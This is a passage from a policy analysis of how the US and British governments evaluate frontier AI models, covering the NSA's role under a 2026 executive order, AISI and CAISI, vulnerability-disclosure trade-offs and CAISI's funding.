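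**Sharing the results.** The officials who run the process share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". It isn't clear who decides what is appropriate. Senator Ted Budd, in his June letter to the White House, took this to be the NSA director's decision. That may be true in practice, since the NSA will probably hold the results, but the sentence that gives the director authority is about the threshold, not sharing results. The order doesn't provide for sharing assessments with the public.

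Developers can refuse to take part in any of this, because the order rules out compulsory licensing or clearance. The Congressional Research Service notes that the process will have gaps if major developers decline, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

The order gives CAISI no role of its own in any of the six steps. It can contribute through NIST, whose director must take part in the consultations and is now also CAISI's acting director. CAISI may do more than the order indicates. In July, Transformer wrote that CAISI would reportedly play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards the White House was working on, and the Congressional Research Service says it is unclear which organisations will do the technical work on the benchmark. The NSA could set the threshold while CAISI's engineers write many of the tests without outsiders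 knowing.

The order also covers only cyber abilities. It creates no classified process for biological or chemical weapons, so CAISI's 2025 mandate in those areas still stands.

### How the order changed after May

Trump was due to sign an earlier version in May but postponed it hours before the planned announcement, telling reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and that it could hurt American companies competing with China. The White House didn't publish that version, so the comparison below depends on the unnamed sources in CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*.

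| | May draft, as CyberScoop's sources described it | Order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Time for government testing | 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| When that time ends | Public release | Release to trusted partners |
| The NSA's part | Conducts classified evaluations | Helps to build the classified benchmark; its director sets the threshold |
| NIST's part | Helps to define which models are covered | Gives advice when consulted |

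The window is shorter, but the two periods also end at different points. If the government has a model for 30 days before trusted partners get it, and they have it for a month before its public launch, officials will get it about 60 days before the public does. The government may still be testing the model during the second month, but the order doesn't guarantee continued access.

On AISI's 2024 timetable, a 30-day review could include the light automated tests and the follow-up manual ones, but probably not the weeks of expert probing, which matter most for the models the order is about.

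If CyberScoop's sources were right, NIST's role shrank between the two versions, while the NSA's remained central. A former federal official who had seen the draft told CyberScoop that intelligence agencies had been able to examine models before, but with "a lot of hand holding" from the companies. The official said the government now felt ready to test a model by itself. This is one anonymous person's account, but it helps explain why officials wanted their own process instead of a bigger role in CAISI's.

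### The memorandum of June 2026

Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is addressed to 15 officials, including the heads of the CIA and the FBI. The Commerce Secretary isn't one of them, and the text doesn't mention CAISI.

Most of the memorandum is about how the armed forces and intelligence agencies should buy and use AI. It deals with threats in a few places:

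- Theft of American models. The Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director had 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies, through the NSA's AI Security Center. One concern is "malicious distillation", in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a better one. The partnerships can include sharing threat intelligence, vetting staff and staging mock attacks together.
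- Foreign AI. The Director of National Intelligence must give priority to collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI that threatens the country's security or economy.
- Weak or unreliable systems. The Department of War, through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security, "at appropriate classification levels". Two White House officials review the methods before any publication.

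The second item overlaps with CAISI's job of assessing the AI systems of America's adversaries, though the two can complement each other. CAISI downloads a Chinese model and measures what it can do, while an intelligence agency can try to find out what its developer or the Chinese government plans next.

The Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times noted that the memorandum's passage on threats does not mention CAISI. This is weaker evidence of lost influence than it seems, because the memorandum instructs agencies that use AI for national security, and CAISI mainly tests AI.

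The memorandum's less noticed rescission of Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 may matter more to CAISI. The White House accused the Biden directive of having "burdened American AI adoption", according to Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026). That directive had given the civilian institute its place in national security testing, and the new memorandum doesn't restore that place. CAISI's role now rests mainly on Lutnick's statement and the administration's AI Action Plan, which a later secretary or president could easily replace. The new memorandum also called for a classified annex within 90 days, so the public text may not be the whole policy.

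### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. Its head is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who leads the group of agencies that includes the NSA. Trump's announcement, reproduced in AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), named three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

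The US Super Intelligence Force has no known power to test models. The White House hadn't released official details of its powers when the force was announced, according to UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*, which cites the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. The known details come from a copy of the charter that the Wall Street Journal and Politico obtained. In their accounts, the force studies problems and makes recommendations. It has 120 days to write a report on subjects that include cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

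Under the charter, the force will also consider whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get past their models' safeguards. For now, the force can only recommend such a law. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* adds that the force will suggest ways to improve the government's response to incidents under "existing authorities", meaning without new legal powers.

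At its first meeting, in mid-October, the force asked the president's science advisers to study risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. According to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), Clayton said afterwards that the force had also agreed on "a protocol and path" for implementing the White House accord that six technology companies signed in September.

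Members of the force met those companies on 3 December and set dates for several commitments. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, both by the end of 2026. The companies also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

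The force has thus assigned the checking to auditors whom the companies choose and pay, rather than to the NSA or CAISI. This looks more like financial regulation than intelligence work, which is less surprising given that Clayton was a corporate lawyer and then chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). He has pointed to the SEC and the Federal Reserve as models for managing AI risk.

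The force is closest to shared advice on the scale of ties. An intelligence chief now has a leading voice in AI policy, and the president could later give him authority over testing, but nothing public shows he has it yet.

### From "Safety" to "Security" in Britain

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced AISI's new name at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. The government said that the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Bias and freedom of speech had been a small part of the institute's work, so the announcement restricted its future work more than its existing work.

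The more practical changes were new partnerships. AISI created a team on criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing and domestic security. It would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence, and more closely with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). But AISI stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the name change did not give any security agency authority over it.

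The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency and the NSA's closest counterpart. Unlike most of GCHQ, the NCSC exists largely to advise the public and businesses, so it has good reason to want AISI's findings published. In the Zero Energy test, the NCSC advised on the network's security design and on how organisations should respond to the results, while AISI ran the models and reported the scores. The public parts of the arrangement are therefore closer to shared advice than to joint testing.

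AISI has a closer personal link with GCHQ. In September 2025 a former GCHQ chief AI officer became AISI's interim director, as Transformer first reported. Someone from that background knows what attackers can do and which officials to call, but is used to working in secret. AISI didn't become noticeably more secretive after the appointment. It published its Frontier AI Trends Report three months later and went back to naming models in 2026. Henry de Zoete now runs the institute.

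Transformer considers AISI more influential across government than CAISI. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, so the institute can reach the centre of government without going through GCHQ. To meet the same need for secret expertise, Britain brought some of it into the civilian institute, while the United States gave a security agency its own process.

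Outsiders know much less about AISI's classified work. Some of what it sends its national security partners probably never reaches the public. Britain could be testing jointly with GCHQ, or even have a classified process like the NSA's, without outsiders knowing. The American process is easier to describe mainly because Trump set it up in a published order.

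## Should a security agency run the evaluations?

In May 2026, while the White House was drafting its executive order, spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about which of them should test AI models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). The order settled the dispute for cyber abilities by giving the NSA the lead. A later president could decide differently, and other governments face the same choice.

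Governments have three main options. They can have a civilian body run the tests with advice from security agencies. They can split the work, so that a civilian body runs open tests and a security agency runs classified ones. Or they can put the whole evaluator inside a security agency.

| | Civilian body with security advisers | Split between open and classified tests | Evaluator inside a security agency |
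|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest example | AISI, as far as the public can see | The United States since June 2026, on paper | None of the main bodies |
| Knowledge of secret threats | What the advisers choose to share | Full on the classified side | Full within the agency's own field |
| Publication | Possible for most results | Possible on the open side | Rare |
| Range of risks | As broad as ministers allow | Broad, if the civilian side keeps its remit | Mostly security |
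| Interest in using the abilities it tests | Small | Large on the classified side | Large |
| Pool of recruits | Widest | Wide on the open side | Mostly people who can get a clearance |
| Weight in government | Depends on its links to ministers | Depends on which side officials listen to | Probably greater, though the evidence is thin |

The American arrangement isn't a fair trial of the split design, because the civilian side has stopped publishing its regular assessments.

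### What a security agency can offer

Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said in May that it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models that people could use for hacking or cyber-defence. A test with Anthropic's Mythos supports his view. The model found weaknesses in highly sensitive government computer systems within hours, according to an unnamed official in the Associated Press article *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Anthropic ran the test with American intelligence agencies, and a tester without a clearance could not have taken part.

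Senator Mark Warner of Virginia overstated the result when he told a hearing on 11 June, citing NSA director General Joshua Rudd, that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. The official said only that Mythos had identified weaknesses in that time, which doesn't mean it could exploit them. The exercise was still valuable, because tests on AISI's mock networks can't establish how a model would do against a real, well-defended one.

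But a government can run such tests without putting a security agency in charge of evaluation. CAISI's agreements with developers already allow for classified testing. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the NSA and CAISI, a civilian body, both had access to Mythos Preview, while CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency, did not, despite its security mission. Himes himself wanted the Commerce Department to have a role too.

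Security agencies also have cleared staff, secure computers and years of practice at breaking into networks. A civilian body would need a long time to build all that, though it can borrow some of it when the agencies don't need it themselves. Evaluating models also takes more than skill at attacking networks. CAISI is small but has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI, according to Transformer. No single agency covers every risk. The NSA knows about cyberattacks, but the Energy Department knows more about nuclear weapons, and neither is the obvious authority on a new virus.

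An evaluation team inside the NSA would not necessarily be better funded than CAISI, even though the NSA's budget, which is secret, is certainly far larger. The June order relies on money that agencies already have, as the Congressional Research Service points out, so the team would have to compete with spying and network defence for funds.

CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the June decision to restrict Anthropic's models. A security agency might carry more weight in such decisions, but there isn't much sign that the NSA's views counted for more in this one. Transformer repeats Politico's list of seven officials who weighed in when the White House first responded to Mythos, and none of them worked for the NSA. Parts of the NSA then lost access to Mythos 5 during the export dispute, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).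 Personal access to the president probably mattered more than which agency had run the tests.

### What the public, developers and allies could lose

Agencies built around secrecy will publish less, and secret tests are hard to challenge. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology-policy nonprofit, objects that the NSA uses a benchmark developers can't see or contest to decide what counts as a covered frontier model. In a post quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), he wrote that developers can decline the program but not the label.

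The NSA would struggle to label a model it had never tested, so a developer could probably delay the label until release by not sharing the model. The order also attaches no legal duty to the label, but customers or export officials might still treat it as a warning, and a company that thought the label was a mistake would have no obvious way to prove that.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu similarly objects that the NSA's director helps to set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. Liu wants the Pentagon to bring in federally funded research and development centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which do long-term research for a government sponsor. These centers already have secure facilities and technical staff,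 and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Officials with security clearances would still make the final decision.

Liu accepts that this would take extra time and money, and a 30-day review would leave little time for it. The centers would also be more independent of the companies than of the government, since the Pentagon pays for much of their work and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. A second opinion from people with clearances would still be an improvement, and the government could get one without publishing anything.

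Another concern is that security agencies will ignore everything except security. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal nonprofit, told AP that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows AI's risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) describes how this happened at the American institute. When NIST held its first workshop for the institute in November 2023, one of the proposed working groups was on society and technology, but it later became the group on safety and security. Oduro, who works at the research institute Data & Society, had asked for every group to cover issues such as discrimination, but that didn't happen.

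Oduro thinks a focus on security leads evaluators to choose harms that look like threats to the state. They still cover child abuse images, for example, but not bias. Her account of the history also weakens the case against security agencies, though. Putting an evaluation body in a civilian department makes a broad remit possible but doesn't guarantee one, since the British and American bodies both moved away from bias while they belonged to civilian departments.

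A small evaluation body can reasonably keep a narrow remit, doing what nobody else can and leaving discrimination and consumer protection to other offices, if those offices can get the access and skills to test models themselves. But an agency focused on hacking might neglect other security risks too. The NSA's new process covers only cyber abilities, and in August the White House told major developers that its testing program would leave out open-weight models, according to Defense One. CAISI's published assessments have been about those models, so the government still needs someone to assess them.

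Hickok objects on privacy grounds that the NSA will get early access to systems trained on enormous amounts of data about ordinary people. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, has said that humans will always check that the agency's use of AI complies with the law. Access to a model doesn't include access to its training data, though models can sometimes repeat parts of it. The larger risk may be how the agency uses a capable model with the data it already holds, and moving the evaluators elsewhere wouldn't prevent that.

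Clearance rules would also make hiring harder. American clearances normally go only to citizens, which rules out many AI researchers, and checks can take months. But some people join the NSA to work on problems they couldn't legally work on anywhere else, and an evaluation body can require clearances only for the staff who need them. There seem to be no public figures on how many good candidates either kind of body has lost because of clearance rules.

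Developers may share less with an agency they are wary of. The Congressional Research Service says companies in the new framework could work more closely with security officials but face more probing questions about a model's design, training data and safety tests. It also warns that hackers might target the sensitive information the government gathers. But so far, companies haven't refused to deal with intelligence agencies. Anthropic let them use Mythos even during a legal dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated the company a supply-chain risk after it declined to relax limits on military use. Kosiba also described many conversations with frontier developers, though he didn't say whether any had shared an unreleased model.

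Hickok predicts that very few foreign governments would trust the NSA to certify AI systems for them. This is plausible for the European Union or Kenya, which belong to the same network of evaluation bodies as the United States, but less so for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Those four countries have shared intelligence with the NSA for decades and might learn more through that channel than from a civilian office. Putting a security agency in charge would probably help cooperation with a few close allies and hurt it with all other governments.

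### Testing a capability and using it

At a conference in August 2026, Kosiba said of the NSA, "We want access to all the models." Defense One notes that "access" could mean using a model through its developer's service, running it on the government's own machines, or receiving it for security testing. An agency that does both security work and evaluations might want all three kinds of access to the same model.

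Defense One, citing the New York Times, reports that current and former officials say the NSA already uses versions of Mythos experimentally. It is using them to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top secret networks* reports that the NSA's AI Security Center is also supplying most of the technical expertise for a joint task force with the military's Cyber Command. The task force will assess how to use commercial models safely on networks with the highest classification levels.

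Rudd runs both organisations. Before his confirmation, he promised in written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) to maintain "a strategic balance" between his roles. He now sets the capability level at which the government asks for early access to a model, and he commands people who could use that model in an attack.

This conflict could bias an evaluation in several ways. An agency that wants early access to more models has a reason to set a low threshold. If it finds a useful ability, it may want to say little about it. It might also exaggerate a danger to keep a model out of other hands while keeping its own copy. Because these incentives could bias evaluations in different directions, outsiders couldn't simply adjust for them.

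No public evidence shows that the NSA has distorted a result for any of these reasons. People who use a tool often understand it best, and the NSA also has to defend military networks, so it is harmed when dangerous flaws go unfixed. Developers also have a conflict of interest when they test the products they sell. Even so, governments have good reason to avoid giving one agency both jobs when they can.

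### Who hears about an unknown software flaw?

If an evaluator gives a new model the code of a widely used program and the model finds a flaw that nobody has reported, the evaluator learns both that the program has a flaw and that the model can find flaws like it. Security researchers call such a flaw a zero-day, because the program's maker has had no time to fix it.

A civilian researcher normally uses coordinated disclosure, telling the software's maintainers first and the public later. Anthropic and its partners have done this with the flaws that Mythos found. One flaw, in a cryptography library called wolfSSL that billions of devices use, would have let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website. The maintainers have fixed it, but the technical details were still secret in May, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026).

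An American intelligence agency that finds a flaw like this has to consider whether to keep it as a weapon. The US government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) sets out how officials decide. "Equities" here means the competing interests of different agencies. The policy favours disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for purposes such as intelligence or law enforcement. The process works roughly like this:

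1. The agency that learned of the flaw submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends either disclosing or restricting it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies in the process, and any with an interest in the flaw can agree or object.
3. If they can't agree, a review board decides, by majority vote if necessary. Its members include the Commerce and Homeland Security departments, the Pentagon and the CIA.
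4. An agency that disagrees with the board's decision can take the dispute to the National Security Council.
5. If the decision is to disclose, the software's maker hears about the flaw, within about a week where possible. If the decision is to restrict, the board reconsiders it every year.

Rob Joyce, who coordinated cybersecurity policy at the White House in 2017 and had previously led the NSA's hacking unit, defended keeping some software flaws secret. He argued that the government might need them against "extremely capable actors" whose activities could otherwise go undetected, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017). But Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, written with Jason Healey, points out that some flaws were so dangerous that the NSA's own hackers wanted to tell the software's maker about them.

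| Who might hear | From a civilian tester | From an intelligence agency |
|---|---|---|
| The software's maker | Soon after testers confirm the flaw | After the review, if the government decides to disclose |
| The AI model's developer | In a private report on what the model can do | Only as much as officials think appropriate |
| The civilian cyber-defence agency | Early, so that it can prepare a warning | During the review, in secret |
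| Officials who carry out cyber operations | If the flaw enters the government's review | Possibly before anyone else |
| The public | The model's score soon, and the flaw's details after a fix | Possibly never |

The contrast is less sharp for an American civilian body than for a private company. The policy applies to departments and agencies across the government, so a flaw that CAISI found could in principle go to the review too, and the NSA would then learn of it before the software's maker. OpenAI did not mention such a review in its account of the two flaws that CAISI reported in ChatGPT Agent. The two kinds of evaluator may therefore differ mainly in who learns of a flaw first and in what they recommend, since a civilian tester has little reason to recommend keeping it secret.

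The 2017 policy also covers only flaws. It doesn't require anyone to decide whether to tell the public that a commercial model has become good at finding them, although that may be the more important discovery. The June order also doesn't set up a board to weigh the public's interest in hearing about a model's abilities. So an intelligence agency could disclose every flaw it found and still keep the model's ability to find them secret.

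Daniel and Healey argue that the process needs to change because AI will find many more flaws. By late May, Anthropic had used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and had found 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Anthropic and outside firms had checked 1,752 of those, and more than 90% were real. If the same share of the rest are real, there are roughly 5,600 serious flaws. A board that reviewed 20 every working day would need more than a year to review them all.

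AI also makes a secret flaw less useful to keep. Suppose someone else has a 5% chance of discovering it each year. The chance that they find it within three years is about 14%. If widely available models raised the yearly chance to 50%, the three-year chance would be about 88%. These percentages are invented, but AI probably does make discovery more likely, because an adversary with a similar model can search the same code. This strengthens the case for disclosure even for officials who care only about national security.

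The June order added another body without resolving the conflict. It directed the Treasury to consult the NSA and others in forming a clearinghouse that finds and confirms software flaws and coordinates patches. The Federal Register text doesn't mention the 2017 process, so it isn't clear what happens when the clearinghouse finds a flaw that the NSA would prefer to keep secret.

The example is a strong reason not to put the whole evaluator inside an intelligence agency. It is a weaker reason to reject the split design, because a civilian body that tests the same model can report the ability independently. Budd asked for something like this in his June letter. This only works if the civilian body keeps testing cyber abilities. If it stopped to avoid duplicating the NSA's work, the public would lose its only government source of information about them.

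### Proposals to move CAISI out of NIST

Some lawmakers had considered moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to another department, according to two unnamed people familiar with talks in the House science committee who spoke to Transformer. The lawmakers' reasons have more to do with authority than secrecy. The Commerce Department exists mainly to promote economic growth, which could conflict with an evaluator's duty to report that a profitable product is dangerous.

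| Possible home | Reason given | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Another office in the Commerce Department, or a separate agency within it | CAISI could have more authority, such as licensing and overseeing outside auditors of AI models | It would still belong to a department that promotes business |
| Energy Department | It has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies | Its weapons expertise is mainly nuclear |
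| Department of War | It has expertise in military uses of AI | It uses the models, and has been in a legal dispute with Anthropic |
| State Department | It has expertise in international diplomacy | Testing software is far from its main work |

The Department of Energy looks like the strongest candidate outside Commerce, because its laboratories have scientists and secure computers but no mission to break into foreign networks. Moving the evaluation body to the Department of War would recreate the NSA's conflict of interest. Developers could also have to negotiate access with a department that is both their customer and their evaluator, and Anthropic is also in litigation with that department.

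The proposals are at different stages. The draft Great American AI Act would have CAISI license auditors, and would move the center out of NIST but keep it within Commerce. Transformer describes the ideas about other departments as preliminary, and said in July that CAISI wasn't moving out of NIST any time soon. However, two former officials told AP that by November CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

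Jay Obernolte's bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, takes a more cautious approach. The text in the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) says the Commerce Secretary "may" study whether to transfer CAISI to another agency of the Commerce Department or make it an agency in its own right. The Energy, War and State departments aren't among the options. Transformer says the bill calls for the study, but the text doesn't require one. The study would also recommend any changes to the center's powers and funding. If the Secretary completes it, two congressional committees must receive it within 30 days.

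The bill would address some of the arguments for closer security ties without moving CAISI. The center could make agreements with developers for both classified and unclassified evaluations, and its director would have to consult the intelligence agencies. The director could also send assessments directly to the National Security Council, which might increase CAISI's influence more than a new parent department would.

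### Would the British arrangement work in the United States?

Britain's intelligence agencies have said that they got access to Mythos through AISI, a civilian body, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In the United States, the order of access was the reverse. AISI has also continued to publish results for named models, including hacking results that one might expect an intelligence agency to keep secret.

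An evaluation body can therefore have close security ties and still publish regularly. AISI's reports on Mythos and the Zero Energy range are detailed, so security advice hasn't reduced them to vague summaries. But the public can't rule out that the ties affect what AISI publishes, because it can't see what AISI has withheld or whether a security official asked it to.

This arrangement would be difficult to copy in the United States. AISI's main security partner in its cyber work is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the public-facing arm of GCHQ. The closest American equivalent, CISA, is not part of the NSA and did not have access to Mythos in April. The NSA also has defensive duties, but much of its work is secret, and it has less reason than the NCSC to want a civilian partner's findings published.

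AISI is also much larger than CAISI, and its chief technology officer advises the prime minister. AISI therefore has the staff and political backing to bring in security experts and still make its own decisions. As a small center with an acting director, CAISI would find it harder to say no to the NSA.

Most frontier developers are American, and the US government can restrict their exports, buy their products or exclude them from contracts. Britain has less power over them, which may make AISI a less threatening partner. But Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that because these are American laboratories, the United States should be able to do what AISI does.

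The most transferable part of the British model is probably its division of labour, in which security experts help design a test, and civilians run it and report the score. CAISI could work this way from within NIST, with CISA and the NSA as advisers, if the White House let it publish the results.

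## How much money do these bodies have, and where does it come from?

Congress let CAISI spend up to $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in September. That figure has barely changed since, because a stopgap law keeps most federal spending near its 2026 level until 11 December, according to the law firm Akin's briefing *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). AISI probably has between $80 million and $90 million a year.

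| Body | Annual funding | Staff | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | About $80–90 million (£60–68 million at $1.33 to the pound) | More than three times CAISI's | Estimate from 2026 comparisons by AP and Transformer |
| CAISI | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, plus perhaps $5 million in temporary money | Roughly 25 on the $10 million alone | Congress's spending agreement for the money; an estimate, worked out below, for the staff |
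| EU AI Office | A share of the European Commission's budget | Testers together with enforcement staff | The Office's place within the Commission |

The EU AI Office also enforces the AI Act, so its total budget would overstate what it spends on testing models. That makes its budget hard to compare with those of the other two bodies.

### CAISI's $10 million and NIST's $55 million

CAISI got $10 million under the 2026 spending agreement, the same as in each of the two years before, as FedScoop reports. The agreement, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, gives "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement as a whole and "up to" $10 million to CAISI. Some reports make CAISI's funding look several times larger than it is. For example, *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* (Cummings, 2026) credits CAISI with the entire $55 million and calls it the largest allocation in the center's history.

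NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts all of the agency's AI work in 2026 at $56 million and 93 posts. CAISI's appropriation is about 18% of that $56 million. The money for NIST's other AI projects, such as a planned manufacturing institute that could receive up to $70 million over five years, does not help CAISI test frontier models.

The same accounts show that NIST doesn't always spend all the money it gets. In 2025 it had $51 million for AI and committed $38 million of it. It had 81 AI posts but the equivalent of only 67 full-time staff. These figures cover the whole AI programme, so CAISI may have spent all its money, but they suggest that it would take a while to hire more testers with a bigger budget.

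### The temporary $10 million

In July 2024 the American institute won another $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which uses federal money to improve government technology. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) says the fund invested because agencies had no standard way to evaluate an AI system before using it. The institute was to build evaluation tools, test models and safeguards, and issue guidance. The fund expected this work to save the government billions of dollars.

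Transformer spreads the award over two years, which adds $5 million a year and brings CAISI's funding to about $15 million in 2026. I'm less sure of the $15 million than of the $10 million, because NIST lists no transfer for 2026 from the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that announced the award. NIST does list a $4.3 million transfer from GSA "for IT modernization" in fiscal 2025. That may be part of the same award, though NIST doesn't name the fund, and CAISI could still have been spending the money in 2026.

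It isn't clear whether CAISI has to repay the money. GSA called it an investment, and Transformer calls it a loan. Haley Stevens, a Democratic congresswoman from Michigan, told FedScoop in 2024 that it was a "one-time grant". If CAISI had to repay all of it, it would owe the equivalent of a full year's appropriation.

Stevens objected that AI safety needs steady appropriations. She and Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who later wrote the bill to put CAISI into law, had asked for an extra $10 million in the regular budget but hadn't got it.

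It is hard to hire permanent staff with temporary money because they still need paying after it runs out. Suppose CAISI had used $5 million a year to hire 25 people. When the award ended, it would have had to take $5 million a year from a $10 million appropriation or let them go. A careful manager would offer short contracts or spend the money on equipment and outside contractors. Recruitment delays also make short awards less attractive to candidates. If it takes six months to find someone and get them cleared, a two-year award pays for only 18 months of work, which may not be enough to persuade a researcher to leave a secure job.

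### Does AISI have six times CAISI's funding, or eight?

Transformer wrote in July 2026 that Britain's AISI had almost six times the funding of America's CAISI. In November, AP put AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's. The estimates differ mainly because AP used CAISI's $10 million appropriation, while Transformer added half of the modernization award.

| If AISI's budget is | Multiple of $10 million | Multiple of $15 million |
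|---|---|---|
| $80 million | 8.0 | 5.3 |
| $90 million | 9.0 | 6.0 |

AP's ratio implies a British budget of about $80 million, and Transformer's implies slightly less than $90 million. The choice between $10 million and $15 million more than accounts for the gap between the ratios, which would have been wider if both outlets had used the same British budget. Rounding, the exchange rate or a different British budget year could explain the difference between the two British figures.

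Transformer's ratio is better for comparing what the two bodies could spend in 2026, if Transformer is right about the temporary money, while AP's is better for comparing what they can count on from year to year. Mistakenly using NIST's $55 million would make it look as if AISI had only about one and a half times as much money.

Transformer also reports that AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. AISI has almost six times the money, so it has up to twice as much per employee. It could spend some of that on higher pay, but the extra computing, outside experts and harder tests it could buy probably matter more.

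### What $10 million buys

In its 2027 request, NIST asks for another $16 million and 34 new posts for CAISI. Because it expects vacancies, it budgets for the equivalent of 25 full-time staff in the first year, at a cost of $5.1 million in pay and benefits, or about $203,000 each. Most of the rest would go on outside research contracts ($3.0 million), other services ($2.7 million), communications and utilities ($1.9 million) and equipment ($1.8 million).

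To turn $10 million into a number of tests, I have assumed the following:

- CAISI spends half its money on staff. This is a larger share than in the request for new money, but a small office has to pay its core team first. It buys about 25 people.
- Sixteen of them test models, for 44 weeks a year each. The others manage the center, write guidance and deal with companies and other agencies.
- A test in depth takes six people eight weeks. This fits AISI's 2024 timetable.
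- Preparing the tasks and writing up the results takes as much work again, so each test uses 96 person-weeks.

Sixteen people working 44 weeks each provide 704 person-weeks, enough to test about seven models. If each test took twice as much work, CAISI could test three or four. Without extra money, NIST expects to publish four reports on frontier models in 2027, which is within that range. With the increase, it expects to publish eight. CAISI doesn't publish every test, so the number of reports isn't directly comparable, but it suggests that the estimate is about the right size. Either way, CAISI can't study every important release in depth.

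Computing costs less than one might expect. In AISI's December test on the Zero Energy network, GPT-6 Astra's median attempt cost $429. At that price, a full evaluation of 100 tasks, with ten attempts at each, would cost $429,000 per model, or about $3 million for seven models. Most tasks are much shorter, so the true figure is probably lower. Running a large open-weight model could cost more, because the government would have to buy or rent the machines.

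Building a test can cost more than running it. AISI took five months to make Zero Energy. If six people had worked on it full-time at NIST's average cost, their pay and benefits would have come to about $500,000, a hundred times the price of those dozen attempts. AISI hasn't published the size of the team, so six is a guess, but even a much smaller team would have cost far more than the attempts.

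The government is least competitive on pay. NIST would offer most of its new AI scientists a salary of $143,913 or $169,279. One post at each level is for a senior specialist in cyber offence, whom AI companies and security firms would also want to hire. If we assume that such a specialist could earn $500,000 a year in salary and shares at a leading AI company (some earn far more), the better-paid government post would pay about a third as much. Paying 25 people $500,000 each would cost $12.5 million before benefits, which is more than CAISI's entire appropriation.

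Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also told the House science committee in July that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop. He wanted an organisation that could attract them for "tours of duty". This is a realistic way to hire people who would never spend a career in government. But CAISI would regularly lose experienced testers, and many of them would be testing models made by companies where they were thinking of working next.

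### Proposals to give CAISI more

In the United States, a law that authorises spending only permits it. Congress provides the money separately, through an appropriation, so a bill can authorise $20 million a year for CAISI even if Congress appropriates only $10 million.

| Source | Annual amount for CAISI | Kind of proposal | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House appropriations committee | Up to $15 million | Appropriation for 2027 | Not law |
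| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million, 2027–2032 | Authorization | Through the House science committee |
| President's budget | $27 million | Request for 2027 | Not enacted |
| Great American AI Act | $100 million | Authorization | Discussion draft |

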